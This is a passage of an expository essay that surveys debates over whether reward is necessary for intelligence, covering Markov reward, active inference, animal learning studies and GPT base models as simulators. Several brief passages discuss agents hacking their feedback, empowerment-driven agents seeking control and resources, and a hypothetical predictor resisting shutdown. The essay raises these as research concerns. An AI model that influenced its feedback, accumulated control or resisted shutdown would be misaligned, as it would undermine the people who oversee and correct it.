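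A more practical loss comes when goals change. If the robot has only received the sum of both scores, it can't tell how much of it came from being quiet, so it has to learn again when the baby arrives and quiet becomes more important. A robot that learned from the two scores separately can reweight them and change its behaviour almost at once. As with the coin, it helps to have a prediction (here, of each score) and not just a habit.

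Vamplew and colleagues argue that animals work this way. Evolution selects only for reproduction, but an animal has separate drives for food, water, company and sex, and several signals for salt alone. This doesn't rule out a scalar reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) concedes that a fixed formula can combine many drives into one number, and that the agent's state can include whatever changes their relative importance.

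### A task that no standard reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* is about what can be expressed by Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action.

Suppose the robot works two shifts a day, morning and evening, and on each shift it either vacuums or mops. The owner wants both done every day, in either order, so vacuuming twice or mopping twice is unacceptable.

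The state is the shift, and the robot sees each shift equally often whatever it does. A Markov reward therefore consists of four numbers. Let $M_v$ and $M_m$ be the rewards for vacuuming and mopping in the morning, and $E_v$ and $E_m$ those for the evening. Adding up the daily rewards gives

$$[M_v + E_m] + [M_m + E_v] = [M_v + E_v] + [M_m + E_m]$$

because both sides contain the same four numbers. The left side is the total for the two acceptable policies, and the right side is the total for the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the left side would have to be larger than the right. So no Markov reward can express the task. Discounting doesn't help, since it multiplies the evening rewards by the same factor on both sides.

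The task becomes easy once the reward can depend on the previous action. The robot could get a reward of 1 in the evening if it does the chore it didn't do in the morning, and 0 otherwise. Both acceptable policies would then get 1 a day, and the others would get 0. Equivalently, we could add the morning's chore to the state, and the reward would be Markov again.

This repair is easy because the robot has to remember only one action. It is harder when the reward depends on the entire history. After 20 shifts with two possible chores each, there are more than a million possible histories, and the robot will never see most of them.

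*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* sampled 200 random tasks at a time in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting no reward could express some of them. An efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. But even when a task can be expressed in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in both, so the designer needs to know where the robot will work.

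These results limit Sutton's hypothesis about goals if rewards must be Markov. They weaken the reward-is-enough hypothesis much less, because it requires only one expressible reward that takes many abilities to maximise.

### Five axioms for goals

Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, or between lotteries that produce one history or another. Their first four axioms come from the decision theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

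- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the goal prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this stays true when we mix both with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A goal that satisfies all four axioms has a utility function over histories, and better lotteries have higher expected utility. The reward at each step can then be the change in utility. If the utility of the history so far goes from 0 to 3 to 2 to 7, the rewards are 3, −1 and 5, which add up to 7. So the four axioms are enough for Sutton's hypothesis, provided that the reward may depend on the whole history.

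For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, about time. It requires that utility has the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where t is an event, such as vacuuming in the morning, and h is the history that follows it. The reward r and the discount γ may depend on the event, and γ lies between 0 and 1. An earlier event can therefore weaken a preference between two later histories, or remove it, but never reverse it. The two-chore task breaks this axiom. After a morning of vacuuming, the owner prefers mopping in the evening, and after a morning of mopping, the preference flips.

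The resulting theorem settles the hypothesis only conditionally. It shows that a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the goal satisfies all five axioms, but not whether our goals satisfy them. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, stress that the theorem also depends on the definition of a better policy. Bowling and colleagues define one policy as better than another if its histories are eventually always preferred, but other definitions are possible.

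The fifth axiom is the easiest to reject, since people often want variety or care about the order of events. But reward can still express these preferences if memory is added to the state. Rejecting Independence or Continuity is more serious, because without them even a reward that depends on the whole history can fail to express what someone prefers. The strict priority on safety breaks Continuity, since no gamble between a clean kitchen and an injury is exactly as good as a safe, dirty kitchen.

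*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* rejects both, because it treats drives as minimal criteria that an animal has to meet, not as quantities to maximise. Suppose a squirrel wants as much food as possible while keeping its chance of being eaten below 5%. A meadow offers 10 nuts at a risk of 8%, and a hedge offers 4 nuts at 2%, so the squirrel prefers the hedge. If each option is then mixed with an even chance of staying in the burrow, where there are no nuts and no risk, the meadow mixture gives 5 nuts on average at a risk of 4%, and the hedge mixture gives 2 nuts at 1%. Both risks are now below 5%, so the squirrel prefers the meadow mixture, a reversal that Independence forbids.

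A defender of the axioms would say the squirrel should treat being eaten as equivalent to losing a fixed number of nuts. If that number is below 100, the meadow is better in both comparisons, and if it is above 100, the hedge is, so the preference never reverses. This replaces the squirrel's goal with a reward, but the replacement is a different goal. The two sides disagree about whether the original goal was irrational or merely of another kind.

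The same paper cites a proof by Miura that rewards with several dimensions can express strictly more than scalar ones. The two-chore task gives an idea of why. Count vacuuming in one reward and mopping in another, and require a total of at least one of each per day. Among policies that do the same thing every day, exactly the two acceptable ones pass. (A robot that chose its chores by tossing a coin would also pass on average, although it would vacuum twice on some days.)

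Even when a reward can express a goal, it may be a poor tool for reaching it. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues for eliminating the reward function because maximising reward destroys interpretability. With γ = 0.9, for example, an expected return of 0.35 doesn't distinguish a 35% chance of a can on the next step from a certain can ten steps after that. The paper proposes planning instead with predictions of when an agent will reach a goal or violate a constraint. The agent can reuse these predictions in other tasks.

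### The reward side since 2025

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give prediction a larger role than the 2021 paper did. They accept that imitating humans can reproduce many human capabilities to a competent level, and that earlier game-playing systems trained on reward never moved from simulations to the open-ended real world. They now argue that human data isn't enough for further progress, because it can't contain discoveries that no human has made.

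Silver and Sutton also criticise the rewards that developers usually give language models. When a human expert rates a model's health advice, the expert judges it before anyone has followed it, so the model can't learn a strategy that works but that the expert would underrate. They want grounded rewards, which measure what happens afterwards, for example through the user's resting heart rate or exam results. Human opinions can also be grounded, as when someone rates a cake after eating it rather than after only reading the recipe.

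Their main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, using a formal proof system that checks each step. This is good evidence that reward can take a system well beyond the human data it starts from, but weaker evidence that the system could have done without that data.

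Silver and Sutton still think a single grounded reward may be enough to produce broad intelligence, but they acknowledge that it doesn't look like enough for an assistant that people can steer. They suggest that a neural network could compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. For example, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or return exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. Feedback about the user's satisfaction would adjust the network over time.

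This proposal answers several of the earlier objections. The network can combine objectives in ways that a weighted sum cannot, and its input can include enough history to express the two-chore task. The network could also change the kitchen robot's reward when the family looks alarmed. Silver and Sutton make this point about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the Earth's resources into paperclips. They argue that signs of human concern could stop this in time.

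But feedback has to correct the agent before it does damage, and an agent could learn to influence the feedback instead of behaving better, which is a form of reward hacking. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that perfect alignment is not guaranteed. They expect that agents acting on their own for long periods will give humans fewer chances to intervene, and that agents which stop reasoning in human terms may be harder to interpret. The network also has to understand what "improve my fitness" means, which present systems learn largely by predicting text.

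Sutton is more dismissive of language models when he speaks for himself. *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, presents his view that they are a dead end. As the host, Dwarkesh Patel, reconstructs the argument, language models can't learn on the job, so a new architecture will be needed that can, and once it exists, a separate training phase will be pointless. Patel himself argued that language models could be the foundation for learning from experience. AlphaProof's history seems to support him, at least on using them as a starting point.

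Sutton also claims that language models have no goals, since predicting the next token isn't an attempt to change anything in the world. This is true of base-model training, but simulated characters can still pursue goals, and post-training with reward selects for outputs that achieve something.

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, to build agents that never stop learning. According to Sequoia Capital, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their reason is the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations need constant updating. If this is correct, it counts against any system that stops learning after training, including one trained entirely on reward, so it supports continual learning more than it supports reward.

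Silver made a related argument at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where, according to Physics World, he said that giving an AI the knowledge humans already have leaves open how it can learn to solve problems for itself. That is true, but it is a different question from whether intelligence needs reward. A system that learned everything from human text might still be very capable, even if it shows little about how to learn without humans.

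The first slide of a 2025 McGill University lecture on the paper by Silver and colleagues has the title "Reward is Enough" and, below it, "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough". In this revision, reward is one flexible way to represent goals. The revision gives up the definitional claim for reward but keeps the objection that prediction alone doesn't select actions. The lecture adds that the world may be too complex to model in full without goals to direct attention to the parts that matter. Text prediction partly avoids this problem, because human writers have already selected what was worth writing about.

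Abel and Ho make the revised thesis more precise. They compare reward to the syntax of a language, and preferences over behaviour to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different reward functions mean the same thing if they rank behaviour the same way. Other languages for goals include logical conditions on states of affairs, and programs that produce rewards.

They also show why a system might need goals expressed in some language, as well as a stock of good behaviours. Imagine a rat that has learned two routes to a big cheese, one past a small blue cheese and the other past a small pink one. If it averages the two routes, it walks straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones. If it combines the two goals and plans again, it can collect all three. For this it needs to know where the cheeses are and which ones it wants, but it doesn't need more training with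 reward.

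## Rats and active inference: learning and acting without reward

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published a test of whether real rats learn the layout of a maze before they find food in it. Hungry rats ran the maze for 17 days. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. Another group never found food. A third group found none for the first ten days, then found it every day from day 11.

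The rats that never found food improved only a little over the 17 days, as a plot of the data in Macmillan's *Latent Learning* shows. The third group, which found no food for the first ten days, did no better during that time. On day 12, after a single meal in the maze, its errors fell sharply, and it was soon doing about as well as the rats that had found food from the start. The third group must have learned a lot about the maze before it found food without showing it, which psychologists call latent learning.

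The speed of the change is important. Suppose a rat learned only from food, in the simplest way, with each run passing the value of the food back by one junction. After the first meal, only the last junction would have any value, and a maze with ten junctions would take ten meals to learn. A rat that already knows which turn leads where can work backwards from the food through the whole maze at once. (Some reward-based methods credit every turn of a successful run, but they would also credit the wrong turns that the rat took on day 11.)

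*Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviews 48 introductory textbooks and lists their persistent errors. The list includes the claim, often made in textbooks, that the experiment proved learning doesn't need reinforcement, the psychologists' term for reward and its effects. It also includes the claim that behaviourist theories couldn't account for the results. The rats may have had rewards that nobody counted. Even the group that never found food improved a little, so reaching the end may have been pleasant in some way, perhaps just because it got them out of the maze.

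Curiosity is another possible source of reward. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes the traditional view that curiosity evolved because it helps animals to get rewards. On that view, rats explore because exploring led their ancestors to rewards, but that isn't reward in the rat's own training. A reward for novelty within the rat's own life is a better reply because experimenters could look for it. However, such a reward would carry no information about where food will turn up, so the rats still learned the layout without the food reward that later made it useful.

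Engineers still aim to give artificial agents this ability. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) includes it in a list of capabilities for agents that keep learning, which should pick up reusable knowledge without the task reward and transfer it efficiently once it matters for reward.

Tolman explained latent learning by proposing that rats form a cognitive map. The best-known evidence for such maps comes from a different experiment, in which rats learned an indirect route to food. When that route was blocked and they had to choose among many new paths, they favoured the one that led directly towards the food. A meta-analysis, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), finds that this result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of rats taking shortcuts. But latent learning doesn't require a map good enough for shortcuts. A rat could just know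 which junction follows each turn, and that is already a world model.

The rats learned the maze without food, but ran it efficiently only once there was food at the end. Similarly, in the coin example, knowing the probabilities was not enough to choose a guess without also knowing the payments.

### Dopamine signals that carry no value

Two studies from 2025 found dopamine signals that don't fit the standard account of dopamine, a chemical brain cells use to communicate. In that account, dopamine signals errors in predicting reward. If an animal gets more reward than it expected, dopamine rises, and the animal becomes more likely to repeat what it did.

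In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in rats during a form of latent learning called sensory preconditioning. The animal first learns that one neutral cue follows another, and only later learns that the second cue predicts a reward. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting both the neutral cues and the reward. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish that dopamine caused the latent learning.

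*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) also tested cause and effect. Thirsty mice earned a reward by choosing the left or right port according to whether a burst of overlapping tones was mostly low or mostly high. In the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, dopamine rose when a mouse turned to the side opposite the recording and hardly responded to the reward.

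Greenstreet and colleagues argue that this signal is an action prediction error, the difference between what the mouse did and how strongly the brain had predicted it. If the prediction for going left was 0.5 and the mouse goes left, the error is 0.5. When the prediction has risen to 0.9, the error is only 0.1. The signal behaved accordingly:

- It shrank as the mice learned the task.
- It was smaller when a mouse had just made the same choice after the same sound.
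- It grew when white noise replaced a familiar sound, even though the mouse made a familiar movement.
- It did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than usual.

The researchers then used light to trigger dopamine release in this region as the mice made their choices. Over a session, the mice increasingly favoured the side that the stimulation reinforced. The stimulation had no such effect when it came with the outcome instead of the choice, and the mice did not come to prefer a place where they received it, so it doesn't seem to have worked as a reward. In a separate test, destroying the dopamine neurons that supply the region made mice learn more slowly and reach a lower peak performance.

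But action prediction errors can't teach the task alone. Suppose a mouse starts by choosing each side half the time. Going left makes left more likely next time, and going right makes left less likely by the same amount, so on average nothing changes. In Greenstreet and colleagues' computer model, a learner with only action prediction errors stayed at chance, one with only reward prediction errors learned the task, and one with both learned it faster.

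Real mice seemed to use the two systems in that order. Switching off cells in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but the effect grew consistently once the mice got more than about 65% of trials right. So the reward system apparently finds the right action, and the other system learns to predict it and eventually takes over. In primates, the region corresponding to the tail of the striatum keeps such habits for more than 100 days without reinforcement. Similarly, in Self-AIXI and AlphaZero, one part finds better actions and another learns to predict them.

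Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the same region responds to threats such as a puff of air, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw this in their mice too. They suggest that separate groups of neurons may carry the two signals. Their results are good evidence that brains have teaching signals other than reward, but the mice still needed reward to learn which port to choose.

### Active inference

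The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed active inference, first as a theory of the brain. An active inference agent acts to make its observations match its expectations about itself. Levine gives the example of a creature that expects its body temperature to be 37°C. Being cold surprises it, so it puts on a coat.

The agent chooses the policy π with the lowest expected free energy:

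$$F(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[-\ln g(x_t)\big] - \sum_t I_\pi(z_t; x_t)$$

Here t counts time steps, x is an observation, and z is the state of the world, which the agent can't see directly. The goal distribution g gives a high probability to observations the agent prefers. The symbol E stands for the average over the observations the agent predicts if it follows π. So the first term, the preference term, is the average surprise measured against g. It is small when the agent expects to observe what it prefers.

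The second term is the information term. I is the mutual information between the state and the observation, which measures how much the agent can expect the observation to reduce its uncertainty about the state. The mutual information has a minus sign in front, so informative policies score better.

An agent faces two doors, with a prize equally likely to be behind either. It can first read one sign or do nothing, and then it must open a door. One sign names the door with the prize. Another gives the soup of the day, which is equally likely to be any of four soups. The goal distribution gives 0.9 to finding the prize and 0.1 to finding an empty room, and assigns equal probability to everything the agent might see in the first step.

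| Policy | Average surprise | Information | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the prize sign, open that door | 0.11 | 0.69 | −0.59 |
| Do nothing, open the left door | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Read the soup sign, open the left door | 1.20 | 2.08 | −0.88 |

Reading the prize sign gives the agent ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information because it reduces two equally likely possibilities to one. Opening a door without reading the sign gives the same information later, when the agent sees whether it guessed correctly. The first two policies therefore differ only in the preference term. An agent that planned both steps and cared only about the prize would also read the sign.

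The information term makes a difference if the agent looks only one step ahead. The first step offers no prize, so a short-sighted reward maximiser has no reason to read anything. An active inference agent does, because it counts the 0.69 nats of information immediately. Levine describes this as a substitute for planning that takes less computation.

But it is an imperfect substitute. Reading the soup sign gives the agent ln 4, or 1.39 nats, of information, and opening a door afterwards gives another 0.69. The soup policy therefore has the lowest F, so the agent learns about soup and finds the prize only half the time. It would read the prize sign instead if g made the prize more than 16 times as probable as the empty room, for example by giving them 0.99 and 0.01. In practice, the numbers in g set how much weight the agent gives to the prize relative to learning, even though they look like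 probabilities.

### Is the preference term just reward?

We can turn any reward r over a finite set of observations into a goal distribution:

$$g(x) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{r(x')}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln g(x) = r(x) + \text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for every observation, so over a fixed number of steps it doesn't affect which policy is best. Minimising the preference term is then the same as maximising expected reward. In the example, a reward of 2.2 for the prize and 0 for the empty room gives the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 above, and raising the prize's reward to 4.6 gives 0.99 and 0.01. The main objection to active inference as an alternative to reward is that the log probabilities it uses as preferences seem to be rewards under a new name.

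Because of the information term, the two kinds of agent don't always act alike. In *Reward Maximization Through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023) work out when they do. They consider what happens as g concentrates on the observations with the highest reward, which makes the information term matter less and less. In that limit, when the agent can't see the full state, standard active inference is sure to find the reward-maximising action only if it plans a single step. A newer version, sophisticated inference, finds it over any finite number of steps by working out what the agent would believe after each possible observation and what it would then do.

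In *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Tschantz and colleagues (2020) compared active inference with control as inference, a branch of reinforcement learning that also treats choosing actions as a problem of probability. They found that the main difference is that active inference builds value into the observations the agent expects, while control as inference keeps it in a separate variable that stands for acting optimally.

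In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021), Millidge, Tschantz and Christopher Buckley added a criticism of the information term. Active inference agents form beliefs by minimising a related quantity, the variational free energy, an upper limit on how surprising the current observation is. Millidge and his co-authors argue that the natural extension of variational free energy to the future differs from the formula above and discourages exploration. On this view, the theory's curiosity doesn't follow from minimising surprise and has to be added.

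Defenders reply that reward has no special role in active inference. *Active inference: demystified and compared* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2021) treats a reward as one more observation that an agent may or may not prefer. It also describes agents that learn their preferences in environments with no rewards. The information term isn't a reward attached to an observation either, since reading the prize sign adds 0.69 nats the first time and nothing the second, when the agent already knows the answer.

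The last point is correct, but a reward that depends on the agent's history, like the one that solved the two-chore task, can fall to zero after the first reading. The defence does show that an active inference agent can work without anyone sending it a reward signal. This is only weak evidence against the constructive claim, because the comparison by Sajid and colleagues used a small standard test environment. The agent also still needs to rank outcomes, since F is itself a ranking.

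### The dark room

Another objection is that an agent that minimises surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, which animals don't do. If the agent watches the bent coin, its average surprise is at least 0.61 nats per toss, however well it predicts. In the dark room, it soon knows exactly what it will see next, so its surprise is close to zero.

Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark answered in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012) that surprise depends on what kind of creature is in the room. A human body expects food, warmth and company. Someone who stays in a dark room gets hungry, which is very surprising for a creature that expects to be fed. In the formula, g represents these expectations. The information term also gives the agent a reason to leave, because it can't learn much in an empty room, but only while there is something left to learn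 elsewhere.

The reply works, but it reveals that g isn't a prediction in the ordinary sense. Someone who has gone hungry in the same room for a week should predict more hunger, and log loss would punish them for predicting dinner. The active inference agent goes on "expecting" dinner anyway, which is why it gets up and looks for some. If g learned from experience as the rest of the agent's model does, the agent could adjust its expectations to the room and stay. (A predictor whose outputs influence its own data could likewise gain from making the data easier to predict.)

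So the theory needs two distributions, one that changes to fit the evidence and another that resists changing. The second is a goal, whatever we call it. Evolution presumably set it for animals, but a machine's designer would have to choose it or choose how the machine learns it.

### Agents that keep their options open

In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) describe the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to keep moving through as many different sequences of actions and states as possible. The agent doesn't need a list of preferred observations. An animal following this principle would seek food because starving would leave it unable to do anything else.

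The score for a path is

$$R = -\sum_t \gamma^t \ln\big[\pi(a_t \mid s_t)^{\alpha}\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)^{\beta}\big]$$

where s is the state, a is the action, P is the probability of the next state, and γ is the usual discount. The weights α and β set how much variety in actions and variety in states count. An agent that might do any of four things with equal probability gets ln 4, or 1.39 nats, for that step if α is 1. An agent that has only one thing to do and one possible result gets nothing.

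A hungry mouse at a fork shows how a goal can come out of this. One path leads to a field where the mouse can move in four directions at each step but starves after three steps. The other leads through a corridor, where it can only move forward for two steps, to a field with plenty of food, where it again has four directions and can stay alive indefinitely. In this example, γ is 0.9 and each move has only one possible result.

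The field without food is worth 1.39 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or 3.8 nats. The corridor is worth nothing for two steps, but the field beyond it is worth 13.9 nats on arrival, which discounting reduces to 11.2. The best policy under this principle always keeps some randomness, because randomness adds to the score, but it takes the corridor about 99.9% of the time. An observer would say the mouse was looking for food, although food is not part of the score.

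Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that path entropy is the only measure with certain natural properties, such as adding up over time. In their simulations, agents showed a basic form of altruism and behaviour that looked like dancing and hide-and-seek. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) compares active inference with a version of the maximum occupancy principle that works from an agent's beliefs. Both combine exploring with staying alive, but in fundamentally different ways.

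Path entropy replaces reward here, but it still ranks outcomes, with starvation near the bottom. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* calls the formula a reward function. The designer still influences what the agent does, for example by choosing which actions count as different and which states end the path. The formula also has no obvious place for a task. If checkmate ended the path, a chess-playing agent would have a reason to avoid winning as well as losing, because either would leave it with nothing more to do.

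The life-preserving part of such behaviour is also easy to express as ordinary reward. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) shows that the problem of surviving in an environment reduces to reinforcement learning with a specific reward function.

Thomas Ringstrom makes a more practical case against reward in *Reward is not Necessary* (2022). An animal learns about new aspects of the world throughout its life, and the number of possible combinations of these aspects grows exponentially. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the animal is hungry and whether the gate is open, make 1,024 combinations. Somebody would have to decide how good each combination is before the animal experienced it, and Ringstrom sees no obvious way to build those values out of simpler rewards.

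For each policy that pursues a goal, his planner first predicts where and when the agent will end up if it starts in a given state at a given time. The planner can chain these predictions, so it can combine "fetch the key" with "go through the gate" without learning the combination from scratch. It can also predict the state of the agent's body, such as how hungry the agent will be on arrival.

The agent chooses between plans using empowerment, the measure of control that Hayashi and Takahashi applied to Self-AIXI. If a robot can already reach four rooms, a key that opens four more raises the robot's empowerment from 2 bits to 3. A flat battery would reduce it to 0. The robot therefore has reasons to fetch keys and recharge, even though it receives no reward for either.

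Ringstrom's title is right if reward means a signal or function that somebody specifies for each task. But the planner still ranks plans by a number that depends on their effects, and plans that give the robot more control score higher. If nothing else enters the ranking, the robot has a reason to keep collecting keys even when nobody needs the doors open. With an ordinary reward, a designer could at least give the keys no value.

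### Defining agency by curiosity and empowerment

In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) tries to use such ideas to define an agent, in order to detect mesa-optimisers, which are trained systems, or parts of them, that pursue their own objectives. In this definition, an agent sustains itself by balancing curiosity, which improves its model of the world, and empowerment, which increases its control.

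Kapelko's evidence is that these two drives cover the goals that are useful for almost any purpose. Acquiring resources and avoiding interference come under empowerment, and self-preservation comes under both. Kapelko found no exceptions, but grants that nobody has a complete list of these goals and that the definition "rests on rather weak formal grounds". The central formula also needs correcting, because it adds empowerment to a quantity that the agent minimises. An agent that followed it literally would try to have as little control as possible.

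Kapelko reintroduces reward to measure how agentic a system is. The method finds one reward function that would produce the system's behaviour and another that would produce an ideal agent's behaviour. It then standardises both, to remove differences that don't affect which policy is best, and measures the distance between them. However, every policy is optimal for some reward, and usually for many that differ in substance. Whether a system looks like an agent could therefore depend on which of these rewards the investigator chose.

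## GPT base models: intelligence trained by prediction alone

The agents described so far all ranked outcomes by reward or by something that served the same purpose, but a GPT base model does not rank outcomes. GPT stands for generative pre-trained transformer, a type of neural network that OpenAI and other companies train on huge collections of text.

The training uses text that already exists. Given the sentence "The dog chased the cat", the network reads "The" and gives a probability to every token that could come next. It might give "dog" a probability of 0.01, then "chased" 0.05 after "The dog", "the" 0.5 after "The dog chased", and "cat" 0.2 after "The dog chased the". The loss for each token is the negative natural log of its probability, so the total loss is 4.6 + 3.0 + 0.7 + 1.6, or 9.9 nats. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output,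 to make these four probabilities slightly higher. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

At every step, the network predicts from the actual text, not from its own earlier predictions. Even if it assigned "old" a much higher probability than "dog", the next context is still "The dog". The network does not go on to generate a text beginning "The old", so that continuation never gets a score.

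Running the model differs from training it because the sampling loop adds the model's own tokens to the context. The weights stay fixed, so earlier text can influence later text only by being in the context.

With this loop, a base model can translate, although nobody trained it specifically to do so. The most likely continuation of "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:" is "pain", the French word for bread. The model can also act as a chatbot. A program puts a description of a helpful assistant and a short sample conversation before the user's question, and the model continues with what that assistant would plausibly say.

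### The rule and its characters

The simulator account comes from *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus at Conjecture, an AI safety company. In the coin example, log loss favoured predicting the true probability of heads. For text, it favours giving each possible continuation the same probability as the process that produced the training data would. Janus calls matching these probabilities the simulation objective. If a model matched them perfectly, no statistical test could tell its samples from the training text.

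Janus compares a base model to the laws of physics. These laws govern both rocks and people, but people's goals don't belong to the laws. Likewise, when a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student rather than to physics, even though physical laws govern the student's movements. In this comparison, a base model is a rule for continuing text, and the characters, which Janus calls simulacra, are patterns in the text that the rule continues.

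A test of a base model therefore always measures its performance with a particular prompt. Janus lists results from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in which changing the order of the examples in the prompt raised accuracy by up to 30%, and presenting a list-sorting task as Python code raised it by 400%. The weights were the same each time, so a low score may only show that the prompt led the model to simulate someone who does badly at the task.

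The same weights can also pursue opposed goals. Consider the prompt "Ana wants to buy the boat for as little as possible. Ben wants to sell it for as much as possible. Ana has offered 900 pounds." The probabilities below are invented, but a good model's would follow a similar pattern.

| Text that follows the prompt | 900 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ben asks for" | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
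| "Ben asks for 1,200. Ana offers" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The model pushes the price up when Ben speaks and down when Ana does. No single preference about the price explains both rows. We could write a reward that pays for high prices after Ben's name and low prices after Ana's, but a reward can be trivially constructed this way for any behaviour. The story might also continue with "That night the boat sank", which suits neither of them. The model gives that sentence whatever probability it would have in stories like this one, regardless of either character's plans.

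Janus generalises this into the prediction orthogonality thesis, which says that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own ability. It builds on the older orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and adds the assumption that agents can in principle be predicted. A better predictor therefore doesn't have to simulate more skilful agents. For example, a perfect model of beginners' chess games would play like a beginner.

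The thesis covers what a predictor could simulate, but not which characters a given prompt will produce. Its claim about "any goals" is also hard to test with models trained mostly on text about human goals. The boat example depends only on the weaker claim that one network can simulate characters who want opposite things.

### How a predictor learns to play people

Training text comes from millions of people who disagree with each other, so a predictor might produce an incoherent average of them. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of the articles came from authors who believed a set of claims A, a third from authors who believed a set B, and a third from authors who believed both, including the contradictions. He trained a small network to predict 10,000 of these articles, each ten claims long, without labelling who wrote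 each one.

A simplified calculation shows why it helps to recognise the author. Suppose that A and B are equally large and don't overlap, and that the first claim in an article is equally likely to come from either set. An author who believes both has a 1/32 chance of picking the first five claims from A, while an author who believes only A always does. If the first five claims all come from A, the odds are therefore 32 to 1 that the author believes only A, and the next claim comes from A with a probability of about 0.985. Using this inference to predict which set comes next reduces the expected loss from 0.69 nats to 0.08.

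Andreas found that the network did recognise authors. Of the articles it generated, 31% were consistent with an author who believed A, 33% with one who believed B, and the other 36% only with one who believed both. A simple linear model could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. If each claim is one token, even an ideal reader of the simplified encyclopedia couldn't do better than about 98%. When Andreas set the internal state to its average over articles by A-believers, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time, so it used the information about the author to generate text.

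He also describes an earlier experiment with real text, in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether a review was positive, and it predicted with 92% accuracy whether film reviews had high or low ratings. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews.

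These experiments are good evidence that prediction alone can teach a network about the people behind a text. But a liking for a product is much simpler than a plan, and both networks were tiny by current standards. Andreas also gives more impressive examples from a larger model, text-davinci-002, but they are less relevant because that model had further training after it learned to predict text. In one, a physicist called Pat predicts that a bowling ball and a leaf will fall equally fast in a vacuum, while a Pat who has never seen the demonstration expects the ball to land first. The model also produced inconsistent text, in which someone had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, even though their mother had always made it for them.

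*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes this as role-play by an actor who never settles on a role. Its example is a guessing game in which a chatbot has to think of an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it. A person would choose the object first, but the model only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. After answering that the object is small, isn't alive and belongs in a kitchen, the model might say it was a kettle. If the user regenerates that reply, the model might say it was a spoon.

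Characters work the same way. At any point, many characters fit the text so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out. This is why a conversation can gradually turn a polite assistant into something its designers didn't intend. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own and that there is no "true authentic voice" behind the characters. They also acknowledge that the guessing-game problem is easy to fix by letting the model write the object down in hidden notes. A system with such notes can also commit to a plan, which makes it less like an actor without a fixed role.

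### Does a base model want to predict well?

Janus also argues against the suspicion that there is an agent behind the characters whose one goal is to predict text accurately. Janus argues that such an agent would have reasons to make text easier to predict, improve its own abilities, and avoid being shut down. Base-model training does not select for any of these behaviours.

Suppose that half the letters in the training data begin "Dear Sir" and continue with standard phrases, which cost the model 2 nats. The other half begin "Dear Tom" and continue with gossip, which costs 20 nats. Let q be the probability that the model gives to "Sir" after "Dear". If it gives the rest to "Tom", its expected loss in training is

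$$L(q) = -0.5\ln q - 0.5\ln(1-q) + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 20$$

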